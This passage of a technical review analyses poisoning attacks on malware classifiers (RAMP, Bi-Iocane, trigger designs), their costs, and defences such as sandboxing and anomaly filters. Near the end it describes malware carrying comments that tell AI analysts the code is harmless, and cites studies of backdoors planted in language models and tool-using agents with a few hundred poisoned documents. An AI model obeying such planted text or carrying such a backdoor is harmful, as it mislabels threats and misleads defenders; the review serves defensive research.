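Utomo and colleagues found that a trigger works much better in harmless programs that resemble malware, but an attacker may struggle to find enough of them. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who makes such programs instead. The attacker adds material to an ordinary harmless program until the current classifier scores it as probably malicious, and then adds the trigger. The attacker needs to see the classifier's scores but not its internal workings.

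Such files make strong poisons because their other features are weak evidence that they are benign, so the model learns to rely on the trigger. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used the same effect in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* by picking harmless programs unlike most other goodware and giving them rare trigger values. In one of their tests on rows of EMBER features, 30 poisons, or 0.01% of the benign class, reduced a neural network's detection of triggered malware from 100% to 0.2%.

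RAMP attacks models that read a file's raw bytes instead of prepared features. Xin and colleagues tested it on two neural networks, MalConv and MalConvGCG, already trained on EMBER's files. They updated both networks with 20,000 malicious and 20,000 harmless Windows files, as a company might do each month. RAMP has two versions, padding and shift, which put the added material in different parts of the file. The success rates below are averages over five runs.

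| Model | Poisoning rate (%) | Trigger alone (%) | RAMP, padding (%) | RAMP, shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 65.4 |
| MalConv | 10 | 30.5 | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| MalConvGCG | 1 | 9.6 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| MalConvGCG | 10 | 26.7 | 45.6 | 37.6 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, RAMP had a very large effect on MalConv and a small one on MalConvGCG. *RAMP* states that the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time on MalConv at this rate, but only some individual runs exceeded 90%, and the averages did not. The standard deviation was about 20 percentage points, so an attacker couldn't count on a particular success rate.

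The trigger in these tests was a random string of bytes. When RAMP instead used a trigger that earlier researchers had optimised against the model, it succeeded on MalConvGCG over 99% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, compared with 65% for that trigger alone. MalConvGCG's resistance therefore depends a good deal on the trigger.

### Do the altered files keep their benign labels?

Antivirus engines might also flag a program that looks like malware to a classifier, which would ruin a clean-label attack. Xin and colleagues uploaded 100 altered files from each version to VirusTotal, with a note explaining what they were. In each group, five or more engines flagged only one file, which would count as malware under the EMBER2024 rule. Yet the classifier gave these files an average score of about 0.85, where 1 means certainly malicious.

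However, that rule also requires a benign file to have no detections at all. The altered files averaged 0.52 detections in one group and 0.48 in the other, so some of them would have been excluded from the dataset. Given these averages, and since one file in each group had at least five detections, at most 48 files in the first group and 44 in the second can have had any. More than half of the poisoned files would therefore have passed, and an attacker can upload extra files to make up for the rest.

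When the added material started as pieces of real malware instead of random bytes, the classifier's scores were almost the same, but at least five engines flagged 97% of the files. Bi-Iocane exploits the same gap between engines and classifiers by changing the engines' verdicts while barely changing the features, whereas in RAMP the engines mostly stay right and the classifier is wrong.

The team also checked 1,000 altered files from each version with a program that reads the structure of Windows files, and all of them passed. They didn't run any, arguing that their changes leave the program's function intact. This is a weaker test than the sandbox runs of Severi and colleagues, because a file with a valid structure can still crash. A harmless program that crashes could still poison the model, since its benign label would be correct. The attacker's malware does have to run, and that remains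 untested. If many of the poisons did crash, running them in a sandbox could reveal a suspicious batch of "harmless" programs that do nothing.

### Three defences against RAMP

Xin and colleagues tested RAMP against STRIP and two methods that change the model. Fine-Pruning removes the parts of a neural network that clean files hardly activate, on the theory that they contain the backdoor, and then trains the rest on clean data. Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that a model learns poisoned files unusually quickly, so it sets aside the files with the lowest training loss and trains the model to unlearn them.

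With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean files, STRIP missed every triggered file on both models. The other results are all for a 1% poisoning rate.

| Defence | Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | MalConv | 95.4 | 88.6 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | MalConvGCG | 21.9 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
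| Anti-Backdoor Learning | MalConv | 95.4 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 56.0 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | MalConvGCG | 21.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 50.0 |

Fine-Pruning did not harm the classifiers but left most of the attack in place. Anti-Backdoor Learning ruined both classifiers. Half of the test files were malicious, so a classifier that labelled every file malicious would get 50% accuracy. MalConvGCG may have done this, which would also explain why no triggered malware evaded it.

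The method isolated 1% of the training files, about 320, which would have been enough to hold all 320 poisons. It isolated none of them on MalConv and eight on MalConvGCG, where picking files at random would have found about three. RAMP's poisons are meant to be hard to learn, because their contents contradict their labels. The method selects the files that are easiest to learn, so it isolated hundreds of clean files instead and trained the models to forget them.

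Existing defences also did poorly against Tian and colleagues' attack. Of the eight tested, five didn't work, and the others either damaged the classifier or helped on only some of the datasets.

### Raw-byte models that ignored the trigger

An earlier study made raw-byte models look much safer. In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* (2023), D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested MalConv and a similar network, AvastNet. They trained both on 500,000 files, then updated them with about 64,000 newer ones. In the simplest attack, they added a fixed string of random bytes to harmless programs and kept the correct labels.

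MalConv hardly learned the trigger. Even with 30% of the update data poisoned, it missed at most 8.5% of triggered malware, and it had missed about 6% of the same malware before the update. AvastNet missed up to 39.4%, but its results varied erratically as the team added more poison, so that figure may be partly due to chance. When the team put the trigger in malware and labelled it benign, each model missed about 90% of triggered malware. The models could therefore learn the trigger, but it did little to help them classify correctly labelled goodware.

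D'Onghia and colleagues think the networks' pooling layers are partly responsible. MalConv searches a file for many short patterns and keeps only the strongest match for each one. If a random trigger matches none of them strongly, the network discards it before classifying the file, and adding more copies may not help.

Xin and colleagues got similar results when they used a random trigger without RAMP. The trigger succeeded only 5.5% of the time on MalConv at a 1% poisoning rate. At 10% it reached 30.5%, well above the Milan figures, but Xin and colleagues put their trigger in a different part of the file and updated the model with different data. In both studies, a simple trigger in ordinary goodware was a weak attack at low poisoning rates. RAMP's success on MalConv comes from changing the goodware.

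The Milan team's second attack showed that the choice of trigger also matters. They chose a trigger for its effect on MalConv's internal features, so that it would survive the pooling, and different byte strings could produce the same effect. With full knowledge of the model and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they got all 4,000 triggered malware samples past it. STRIP only partly separated the triggered files, and MNTD did little better than chance, although it was trained on only 400 shadow models.

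That attack depended heavily on what the attacker knew. An attacker without the model's internal values or its training data succeeded at most 32% of the time, with 9% poison. Knowing a fifth of the training data raised this to 38%, with 3% poison. Jigsaw Puzzle was also less reliable when the attacker knew less. When the attacker designed the trigger on a neural network but the target was a support vector machine, a simpler model, 0.1% poison protected 92% of the Mobisec samples but only 20% of Leadbolt's and 13% of Tencentprotect's. Raising the poisoning rate to 0.5% brought all three above 75%.

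Jigsaw Puzzle also attacked an easier target than the raw-byte attacks did. Its classifier takes a fixed list of features as input, so a trigger changes exactly the features the attacker chose. A raw-byte model has to learn to detect the trigger among perhaps a million other bytes.

### Checks that nobody seems to have tried

No one appears to have published a test of the checks below against Jigsaw Puzzle or RAMP, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

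The simplest check on RAMP would be to score new files with the old classifier before retraining. RAMP raises that score to an average of 0.85, which is conspicuous for a file labelled benign. Suppose an update has 16,000 benign-labelled files, including 320 poisons. If the old classifier flags 90% of the poisons and 1% of the rest, the company gets a list of 445 files, of which 288 (65%) are poisons. With only 32 poisons, the share falls to about 15%, but the list has fewer than 200 files. An attacker could aim for a lower score, but that would probably weaken the attack.

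A company would have to hold these files back for checking, which goes against its usual interest because the classifier most needs to learn from harmless programs it wrongly flags. D'Onghia and colleagues point out that this could make a company more likely to add such files to its training data, and they recommend that attackers use them for that reason. The check could therefore work well for detecting an attack but poorly for deciding which files to exclude from training.

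A defender could also search for the trigger directly. RAMP's standard trigger is the same 96 random bytes in each file, in a part of the header that compilers usually fill with nearly identical content. Counting how often each unusual value appears there should reveal a few hundred unrelated programs that share one. This wouldn't work against a trigger that takes a different form in each file, and Xin and colleagues showed that RAMP can also use such triggers.

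Another option is to replace every part of a file that contains no code with zeros before the model reads it. D'Onghia and colleagues discuss this idea, which comes from earlier work on a different kind of attack, and accept that it would defeat their own triggers. It should also remove much of the material RAMP adds, but it would not stop Jigsaw Puzzle, because that attack's trigger consists of real code. Another drawback is that many programs compress or encrypt their code and store it in unusual places, so a classifier that ignores those places may miss real malware.

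That code might also make Jigsaw Puzzle detectable in another way. An average benign app in the dataset has about 50 of the 10,000 features, and the trigger for each of the ten families has between 17 and 47. About 100 otherwise unrelated apps would therefore share a large block of features, and perhaps the same pieces of code. A search for such blocks would also find every popular advertising library, since thousands of apps include the same one, so the defender would have to recognise and exclude those libraries. An attacker could also use different code to produce the same features.

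MNTD could learn to recognise selective backdoors if its shadow models contained them. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest scanning for a backdoor in one family at a time but doubt that this would be enough, because an attacker can split a family into smaller groups and give each its own trigger. Scanning would also take a lot of computation. With 2,304 backdoored shadow models per family, covering all 400 families would take more than 900,000 models. Covering only the 13 largest families, which account for 80% of the malware, would take about 30,000, but would miss an attacker's new family.

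As tested, both attacks modify existing harmless programs. If the company can get the original program from its developer, it can find the change by comparing the two copies, without knowing anything about the trigger, the model or the malware the attack protects. An attacker could avoid this by writing new programs, but writing even the 100 that Jigsaw Puzzle needs would take some effort.

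## What static and dynamic analysis can reveal about each kind of poisoning

Suppose a training set contains two altered copies of calendar.exe, a harmless calendar program. One is labeled malware because a small change misled the antivirus engines. The other is correctly labeled benign but has a trigger in its header. An analyst runs both in a sandbox, and both open a calendar. The malware label is therefore probably wrong, but the sandbox recording doesn't reveal the trigger in the other copy.

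Running a file in a sandbox tests whether its label is correct. Label flipping and label spoofing depend on false labels, so a sandbox can in principle expose them. It can't expose a clean-label attack this way, because the poisoned files are labeled correctly. In the 2020 test by Severi and colleagues, the sandbox correctly classified every harmless program with a trigger as benign, so the results didn't help find the poison.

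Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs a poisoned training set through a sandbox and counts how many poisoned samples are detected, which would be more useful to a defender. Yang and colleagues suggested running doubtful files but did not test the idea. The case for using dynamic analysis to detect poisoning rests mostly on sandbox research that did not study poisoning.

### What shows in the file itself

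Ling and colleagues note that a Windows program can have unused bytes after its headers and sections, and that Windows doesn't load these bytes into memory. Someone can add bytes there, or change certain header values, and the program will normally run as before. Anyone who examines the file can see these changes, but a sandbox recording won't show them.

One trigger that Severi and colleagues put into real programs included a required Windows version of 38078, 41 writable sections and 279 web addresses. An analyst would find that very strange, since most programs have fewer than ten sections. A defender with hundreds of thousands of files has to look instead for the same odd values repeated across programs that otherwise have nothing in common. This is much harder with a blended trigger, such as the Combined one, because its values already occur together in many real programs.

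Label flipping leaves no trace in the files if the attacker edits only the stored labels, as Aryal and colleagues did in their experiment. Static analysis can then show only that a file's label differs from the labels of similar files.

| Poisoning | Static signs | Dynamic signs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Labels that differ from those of similar files | Behaviour that contradicts the label | Good for static checks on artificial errors, weaker on real ones. No sandbox test |
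| Spoofed labels | Many near-copies of one program, perhaps with a different label from the original | Harmless behaviour despite a malware label, or harmful behaviour despite a benign one | Good evidence that the tested filters do little. No test of near-copy limits or sandboxes |
| Obvious triggers | The same rare values in many unrelated programs | Usually none, and the label is true | Good. Isolation Forest found nearly all the rare-value poisons in two studies, when run on suitable features |
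| Blended triggers | Common values that occur together a little too often | Usually none, and the label is true | Good evidence that Isolation Forest fails, finding under 4% of Combined poisons in two studies. Little evidence on clustering |

A defender may need both kinds of analysis to judge near-copies. A hundred variants of calendar.exe with malware labels could be harmless files with spoofed labels, or they could be a real trojan built on top of the calendar, like the doctored programs that antivirus companies received before 2015. Static analysis would find the same near-copies in both cases. If dynamic analysis shows a few of the variants stealing passwords, they are trojans.

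Static analysis can sometimes check labels too, since an expert who reads a program's code can often tell that it is malicious without running it. The statistics that filters use, such as how unusual a file is, can't establish whether a label is correct. Reading code is slow, though, and packing tools can hide the code until the program runs. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that 22% of a collection of 67,000 malware files used a packer or a similar protective tool.

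A trigger could also have effects at run time. The Android attack Jigsaw Puzzle can build its trigger from real code, and if that code ran, a defender might notice many unrelated apps performing the same pointless action. The attacker can avoid this by using trigger code that never runs.

### When the sandbox finds nothing

A sandbox is better at exposing false benign labels than false malware labels. If a program labeled benign encrypts every document on the machine and demands money, the label is wrong. But if a program labeled malware does nothing harmful for two minutes, it may be harmless or it may be malware whose trigger hasn't occurred.

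The results of Severi and colleagues on unaltered files give a rough idea of the difference. Their sandbox judged 7 of 100 malware files benign and none of 100 harmless files malicious. (It used static checks as well as behaviour, so a purely dynamic one might do worse.) Suppose a training set has 300,000 files labelled malicious, and 600 of them are really harmless programs with spoofed labels. If the sandbox finds nothing harmful in any of the 600, and also misses 7% of the real malware, it reports

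600 + 0.07 × 299,400 = 21,558

files as apparently benign. Fewer than 3% of these are poisons.

Now suppose that the 300,000 files labelled benign include 600 pieces of working malware. The sandbox should detect about 558 of them. If it never flags a harmless program, every file it flags is mislabelled. But even if a test finds no errors in 100 files, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, which would add almost 9,000 false alarms and reduce precision to 6%. Finding out whether precision is closer to 100% or 6% would require testing thousands of harmless programs.

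The sandbox is weakest against the label spoofing that is easiest to carry out, because the only spoofing that has fully worked on VirusTotal makes goodware look malicious. If the company has the genuine calendar.exe from its developer, it can run both copies and compare them. A flagged copy that behaves exactly like the original probably has a false label.

### Malware that hides from the sandbox

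Many malware programs check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing malicious if they find any. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) ran 183,340 Windows files, mostly malware, with a tool that could recognise and counter 53 such techniques. More than 40% of the malware collected in 2020 used at least one, compared with about 30% in 2016. These figures count attempts at evasion, so the share of malware that fools a given sandbox may be much lower.

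Maffia and colleagues found that four of the evasion techniques are also common in harmless programs, so evasion alone is not a reliable sign of malware. For example, a harmless program may check the number of processors to decide how to divide its work, while malware may do so to detect a sandbox, since some sandboxes have only one.

Sandbox operators have made their machines look more like real computers, but the differences between the two keep changing. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) compared seven sandboxes with three real computers on which people had installed AI tools. Twelve traces of those tools were present on the real computers and on none of the sandboxes. Older checks for virtual machines no longer reliably separated the sandboxes from the real computers, but checks for these traces did.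 An ordinary criminal might not gain much from the new checks, since malware that ran only on machines with AI tools would spare everyone who doesn't use them.

Language models can help analysts get past the checks. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called ABLE. ABLE gives a model the record of a run that ended suspiciously early, and the model writes a rule that makes the sandbox skip the check responsible. The sandbox runs the file again, and if the rule fails, the model uses the result to write another. ABLE got past the checks in 79% of cases on 334 malware samples, and repeated attempts accounted for 29.5% of the successes. It also identified the malware family in 47% more cases than existing platforms.

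Success here means that the rule took effect and the program ran further than before, which isn't quite the same as revealing harmful behaviour. The tests took 13,778 runs, or about 41 per sample. Many of those runs were for comparing four language models and several ways of prompting them, so everyday use should take fewer. But a defender who barely has the resources to run each file once can't do this for a whole training set.

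### Files that no longer run

Poisoned files such as Bi-Iocane's copies don't have to work as programs. If a spoofed copy of calendar.exe crashes in the sandbox, analysts can't tell from the recording that its malware label is false, because malware that detected the sandbox could leave the same nearly empty recording.

Broken malware is a more serious problem for the argument that running a file exposes a false label. If an attacker changes a piece of ransomware so that engines label it benign, and the change also stops it from working, the benign label is arguably true because the file can't lock anyone's documents. But the file still has the features of ransomware, and a classifier trained on it may learn to label the working version benign. Running the file in a sandbox would confirm its label, as it would for a harmless program with a trigger. Most of the 2020 ransomware variants on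 VirusTotal wouldn't run either, which raised the same question about malicious labels.

Nobody has measured how often this happens with spoofed labels. The closest figures come from Severi and colleagues, who altered malware in a very different way. The sandbox then classified more than a third of it as benign.

A defender could exclude from training any file that does nothing in the sandbox. Dambra and colleagues did this with their malware, keeping only samples that called at least 50 Windows functions, though their reason was that a classifier can't learn anything from an empty recording. A rule like this would remove poisons that crash, but it would also remove malware that detects the sandbox, which is important to include in the training set.

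### What it costs to run everything

Running each of the 600,000 files in EMBER's labelled training set for 120 seconds takes

600,000 × 120 / 3,600 = 20,000 machine-hours.

With 100 virtual machines, this would take a little over eight days, not counting the time to reset each machine between files. A large antivirus company could easily do it once.

The two-minute limit has some support from Küchler and colleagues, who found in 2021 that 98% of the code blocks that malware executes run in the first two minutes. *MLRan* (2025), a dataset of ransomware behaviour, uses a 120-second limit for this reason. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) treats 150 seconds as the minimum for recording a file's full behaviour, which would raise the total to 25,000 hours. Dambra and colleagues allowed up to five minutes because their monitoring software more than doubled the running time of the malware they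 measured. At five minutes per file, the total would be 50,000 hours.

More time in the sandbox doesn't help if the malware needs something the sandbox lacks. *How to Train your Antivirus* used three malware families known to act maliciously offline, because its machines couldn't safely connect to the internet. A defender checking a training set can't choose the malware, and a program that waits for orders from a server will do little offline.

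Retraining takes more machine time. Running the million or so new files that VirusTotal received each day in late 2021 for two minutes each would keep nearly 1,400 machines busy day and night. A company that trains on a small random sample needs far fewer. EMBER2024 took 50,500 files a week, and ten machines could just about keep up with that.

### Running only the disputed files

The company could save money by running only the files whose labels are in doubt, as Yang and colleagues suggest. If these were the roughly 6% with one to three detections, the company would run 36,000 of the 600,000 files. That would take 1,200 machine-hours, or half a day on 100 machines.

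This would probably correct a lot of honest mistakes, because new malware often starts out with few detections. Deliberate poisons are another matter:

- A harmless program with a trigger usually has no detections, so it isn't in dispute. Running it wouldn't help anyway.
- Malware that had got past every engine would also have no detections and would look like ordinary goodware. Running it might well reveal the false label, but the company would never choose it.
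- Goodware with a spoofed malware label usually has too many detections to be near a threshold of four or five.

The choice also does not help a company that follows the EMBER2024 rule, because the company has already discarded files with one to four detections. The remaining files have undisputed labels but can still include poisoned samples.

Running a random sample of 1,000 files through the sandbox takes only 33 machine-hours and can reveal crude attacks. If somebody has flipped 10% of the labels, the sample should contain about 100 wrong ones. The sandbox would miss some of these and wrongly flag some correct labels, but such a high rate would be hard to overlook. The sample is nearly useless against a targeted attack. If 30 of 600,000 files are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains even one is about 5%.

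It would make more sense to use static analysis to choose the files. A company could run a few members of each large group of near-copies, especially where the labels conflict, along with files whose labels don't fit their features. If there were 2,000 groups and the company ran three files from each, that would be 6,000 files and 200 machine-hours. This approach could expose the spoofed copies of calendar.exe, even though the engines agree about them, if some of them run. No one seems to have tested it either, and it would still miss a trigger spread over unrelated programs.

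### Classifiers that learn from behaviour

If triggers in headers don't show up at run time, a company could train its classifier on sandbox recordings instead of static features. The classifier then couldn't learn a trigger hidden in the timestamp, because the timestamp wouldn't be part of its input, but it would be somewhat less accurate. Dambra and colleagues trained the same kind of model, a random forest, on 16,611 harmless programs and equally large samples of malware from 670 families.

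| Features | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Malware families with no errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 36 |
| Dynamic | 94.5 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 69 |
| Both | 96.3 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 67 |

The model trained on behaviour separated nearly twice as many families perfectly from goodware as the static model did, but it did very badly on some of the others. Missing behaviour explains much of this. In more than half of the families, an average of 77% of samples lacked some of the main behavioural features, even though Dambra and colleagues used a sandbox that countered common evasion techniques. Combining both kinds of features did slightly worse than using static features alone, and it would also expose the model to header triggers again.

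Attackers can poison behavioural data too. Malheur is a tool that groups malware samples by their system calls so that analysts can recognise families. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur by adding malware whose recorded behaviour fell between two families.

The grouping method, single-linkage clustering, merges two groups if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. Suppose the distance limit is 0.49, the average value in their main experiment, and the nearest members of two families are 0.8 apart. The families stay separate unless somebody adds a sample 0.4 away from both of those members, which merges the families without changing any of the original samples.

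Biggio and colleagues tested this on half of a collection of 3,131 malware samples. When they added 2% more, or about 30 samples, the number of groups fell from 40 to 5. Adding 5% left only one group. Adding samples with random extra behaviour had no real effect. On a smaller collection from 2013, the attack was weaker and never merged all the samples into one group, perhaps because there were fewer features to change.

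The experiment tested a worst case in which the attacker knew all the data and settings. It also changed recorded features instead of producing new malware and running it, and an analyst would notice that 40 families had turned into one. But the result shows that an accurate recording of malware's behavior can still poison a training set. The experiment assumed that each added sample was real malware that performed the extra actions, so running it again would produce the same recording.

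Later work concerns a different kind of behavioural data, the logs of programs, files and connections on a company's computers. Intrusion detectors learn from these logs what normal activity looks like. If an attacker is already active while the logs are collected, the detector may learn to treat the attack as normal. *Kairos* (2023) calls this a serious threat to all detectors of this type and identifies only one that had been tested in depth against poisoning. It also describes a simpler test, in which a system called ShadeWatcher trained on a day of logs that included attack data and still detected an attack the next day.

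*Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) describes a detector that starts with cautious fixed rules and uses the training data only to reduce false alarms, so poisoned logs can affect less of its behavior. The paper reports that this makes the detector more robust to poisoning, though an attacker could presumably still try to suppress important alarms. *MirGuard* (2025) goes further than earlier work on such systems by assuming that attackers can plant activity in the logs during both training and detection.

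In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues report planting working backdoors in network intrusion detectors by poisoning only 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000. Performance on clean traffic stayed close to normal. They look for such backdoors by comparing the suspect model with a simplified baseline and searching for the features the trigger uses. The same rate might not work against malware classifiers, because network records aren't malware samples and a sandbox produces far more detail about each file. But there is no reason to assume that data is clean just because it describes behaviour.

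### Language models as file analysts

Reading a program's code can settle whether its label is correct, but the main obstacle has been a shortage of experts. In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype that uses a language model to do this work. The model analyzes a file with decompilers and other tools, then writes a report giving the evidence for its verdict. Microsoft reported that on a collection of Windows drivers, 98% of the files Project Ire called malicious were malicious, and it found 83% of the malware. On nearly 4,000 harder files that the company's automated systems could not classify, 89% of the files it called malicious were malicious, but it found only 26% of the malware.

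Those harder files are probably the better guide to how such a system would perform on disputed training labels. A malicious verdict would be good evidence against a benign label. But the system missed three-quarters of the malware, so a benign verdict would be only weak evidence that a file is harmless. The sandbox has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 figures may well understate what a current system could do.

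Malware authors have already started adding text meant to mislead language models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples containing such text, from four malware families, that the security company Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells any AI reading it that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four authors.

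The best of these techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is too unreliable for an attacker who needs a particular file to get through, but it might be enough for one who can upload a hundred poisoned files and needs only some of them mislabelled. Fetterman describes the text as a way of avoiding analysis, and doesn't report anyone using it to poison training data. But if a company used a language model's verdicts as training labels, the text would become a form of label spoofing.

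The text is also easy to find. It has to be readable to work on the model, so a defender can search for it without running the file. Fetterman recommends designing the analysis system to treat anything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. But a company shouldn't label every file with such text malicious, because anyone could then add the text to a copy of calendar.exe and get it falsely labeled as malware, much as AndroVenom did with pieces of known malware.

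## How detection limits which attacks are practical

Poisoned files can pass every filter and still not help the attacker. Suppose an attacker wants antivirus products to block the harmless program calendar.exe and uploads altered copies of it. The company that builds the training set has to collect the copies, and they have to be labeled as malware and pass any filters. The retrained classifier then has to learn enough from them to flag the original program, and the error has to last long enough to help the attacker.

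### What the attacker loses at each step

Losses in the first three steps multiply. Suppose an attack needs n poisoned files in the training set. If c is the share of uploads that the company collects, l the share of those that get the label the attacker needs, and s the share that then survive filtering, the attacker has to upload about

n / (c × l × s)

files. Say n is 100, every copy gets a malware label, and a filter removes half of them. If the company trains on everything it receives, 200 uploads are enough. If it draws a random sample as small as EMBER2024's, about 0.7% of uploads at the 2021 rate, the attacker needs roughly 28,000. A limit on near-duplicates would then discard most of the copies that the company happened to draw.

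The attacker doesn't know these shares. In slides published by Virus Bulletin (2013), Batchelder and Jia listed what an attacker would first have to learn about a company's antivirus automation, including what makes the company accept a sample and whose verdicts it trusts. An outsider can see VirusTotal's verdicts, but no company tells uploaders which of their files it trained on.

The hardest step depends on the kind of poisoning.

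| Kind of poisoning | Hardest condition | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Getting the wrong labels | The experimenters edited the stored labels themselves, which an outsider can't do |
| Goodware spoofed as malware | Getting enough copies collected | Both known attacks use several near-copies per target, which EMBER2024's rule would mostly skip |
| Malware spoofed as goodware | Getting the wrong label | About 29 VirusTotal engines still flagged the malware that Yang and colleagues altered |
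| Obvious triggers | Surviving the filter | Isolation Forest removed all 6,000 poisons of Severi and colleagues |
| Blended triggers | Swaying the model | The Combined trigger, limited to features of real files, worked 17% of the time |
| Infected copies of real programs | Lasting long enough | Microsoft corrected its false alarms of March 2013 within eight hours |

The entry for blended triggers may already be out of date, because Utomo and colleagues made these triggers far stronger by inserting them into goodware that resembles malware. The hardest part of the attack may now be finding enough of this goodware.

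### A percentage or a number of files

Commercial training sets can be hundreds of times larger than the ones in most experiments. In a set of 100 million files, a poisoning rate of 1% means a million poisoned files, roughly as many as the new files VirusTotal gets in a day. A targeted attack might need far fewer. Bi-Iocane's 100 copies per target made up 0.06% of its training set. If the attack's success depends on that percentage, the same attack on 100 million files would take 60,000 copies, or 164 a day for a year. If it depends on the number of copies, the attack would still take 100, or about two a week for a year.

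No published experiment seems to settle whether the success of a poisoning attack on a malware classifier depends on the number of poisons or on their percentage of the training set. Testing this would require keeping the number fixed while making the training set larger. Yang and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 copies per target, but with one set of clean files, so the number and the percentage rose together.

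In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the training set, using language models rather than malware classifiers. They trained models of four sizes, giving the largest over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

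*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that operate software tools. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), on models that match images with text, also found that attack success hardly changed with the size of the training set. The one clear exception was a training set of over a million samples with only 75 poisoned ones.

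Results for image classifiers are less clear. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and found no consistent trend. For attacks that aim to reduce a model's overall accuracy, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that larger training sets seemed harder to poison. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough, but it assumes the attacker chooses that sample's label.

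None of these experiments covers an almost 600-fold increase, from 169,000 files to 100 million, or tests decision trees, which many malware classifiers use. For trees, whether the number or the percentage of poisoned files matters probably depends on what those files have to outweigh.

In the earlier example of the version number 9000, only 20 of 600,000 files already had that number, so adding 6,000 poisons made 99.8% of the files with it benign. In a set of 100 million files with the same proportions, about 3,333 would already have the number, half of them malicious, and 6,000 poisons would raise the benign share only to 82%. Restoring the 99.8% share would take a million poisons, so in this case the percentage of the set that is poisoned matters. If no other file had the number, every file with it would be benign, however large the set was. But the learning algorithm picks the splits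 that reduce its errors most, so it might never use one that separates only 6,000 files out of 100 million.

An attacker's mislabelled copies of calendar.exe have to outweigh the correctly labelled files that resemble it. A little-known program may have only a handful of similar files in a training set of any size, while a program built like thousands of others will have more of them in a larger set. The number of copies an attacker needs probably grows with the training set, but more slowly than the set does.

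If the number of poisoned files matters more than their percentage, random sampling is a useful defence. A company that trained on a random 1% of its 100 million files would keep, on average, one of the attacker's 100 poisoned files. Sampling wouldn't help if the percentage mattered most, because it leaves the percentage unchanged on average.

Some attacks look impractical if they need to poison the same percentage of files in larger training sets. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, tried to hide individual pieces of malware by using three extra file sections as a trigger. To stop LightGBM from detecting the malware at all, they had to poison 8.7% of EMBER's training set on average, or about 52,000 files, compared with 7.5% for a neural network. They estimate that a real attack would need "a few million"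 files to succeed completely.

They also suggest that an attacker could put the trigger into a widely used code library, so that other developers' programs would carry it. This would avoid the upload problem and some of the best defences. A defender who compared a poisoned program with the developer's original would find no difference, because the original would carry the trigger too. Getting the trigger into such a library would be difficult, and nobody is known to have done it for this purpose.

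### What the experiments take for granted

Most of the experiments start with the poisoned files already in the training set. Yang and colleagues state that Bi-Iocane's results depend on the company collecting the files, and they did not test safeguards such as provenance checks.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) make an even stronger assumption, that every file a hypothetical company adds when it retrains its classifier is poisoned. In one experiment, they add 1,000 poisoned files and no new clean files to about 35,000 older training rows. They do this to isolate the effect of poisoning, but a real update would also add many clean files.

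Most backdoor experiments also assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses. Yang, Lie and Papernot give the attacker a tenth of the original training data as well. Knowledge of the features matters less for label spoofing, since Bi-Iocane worked on six kinds of features without it.

Two broader papers make similar criticisms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, argues that attacks are more realistic if the attacker controls only a small fraction of the data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked practitioners how they use AI and found that outsiders often have little access to training data. That finding may not apply to antivirus companies, because they need files from strangers.

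Some of the assumptions in these experiments favour the defender. Bi-Iocane's main experiment had 60 targets, so the filters had about 6,000 poisons to find. An attacker with a single target would add only 100, which might be harder to separate from accidental labelling errors. Most of the attackers also didn't adapt to the defence they faced.

### What companies do, and what they report

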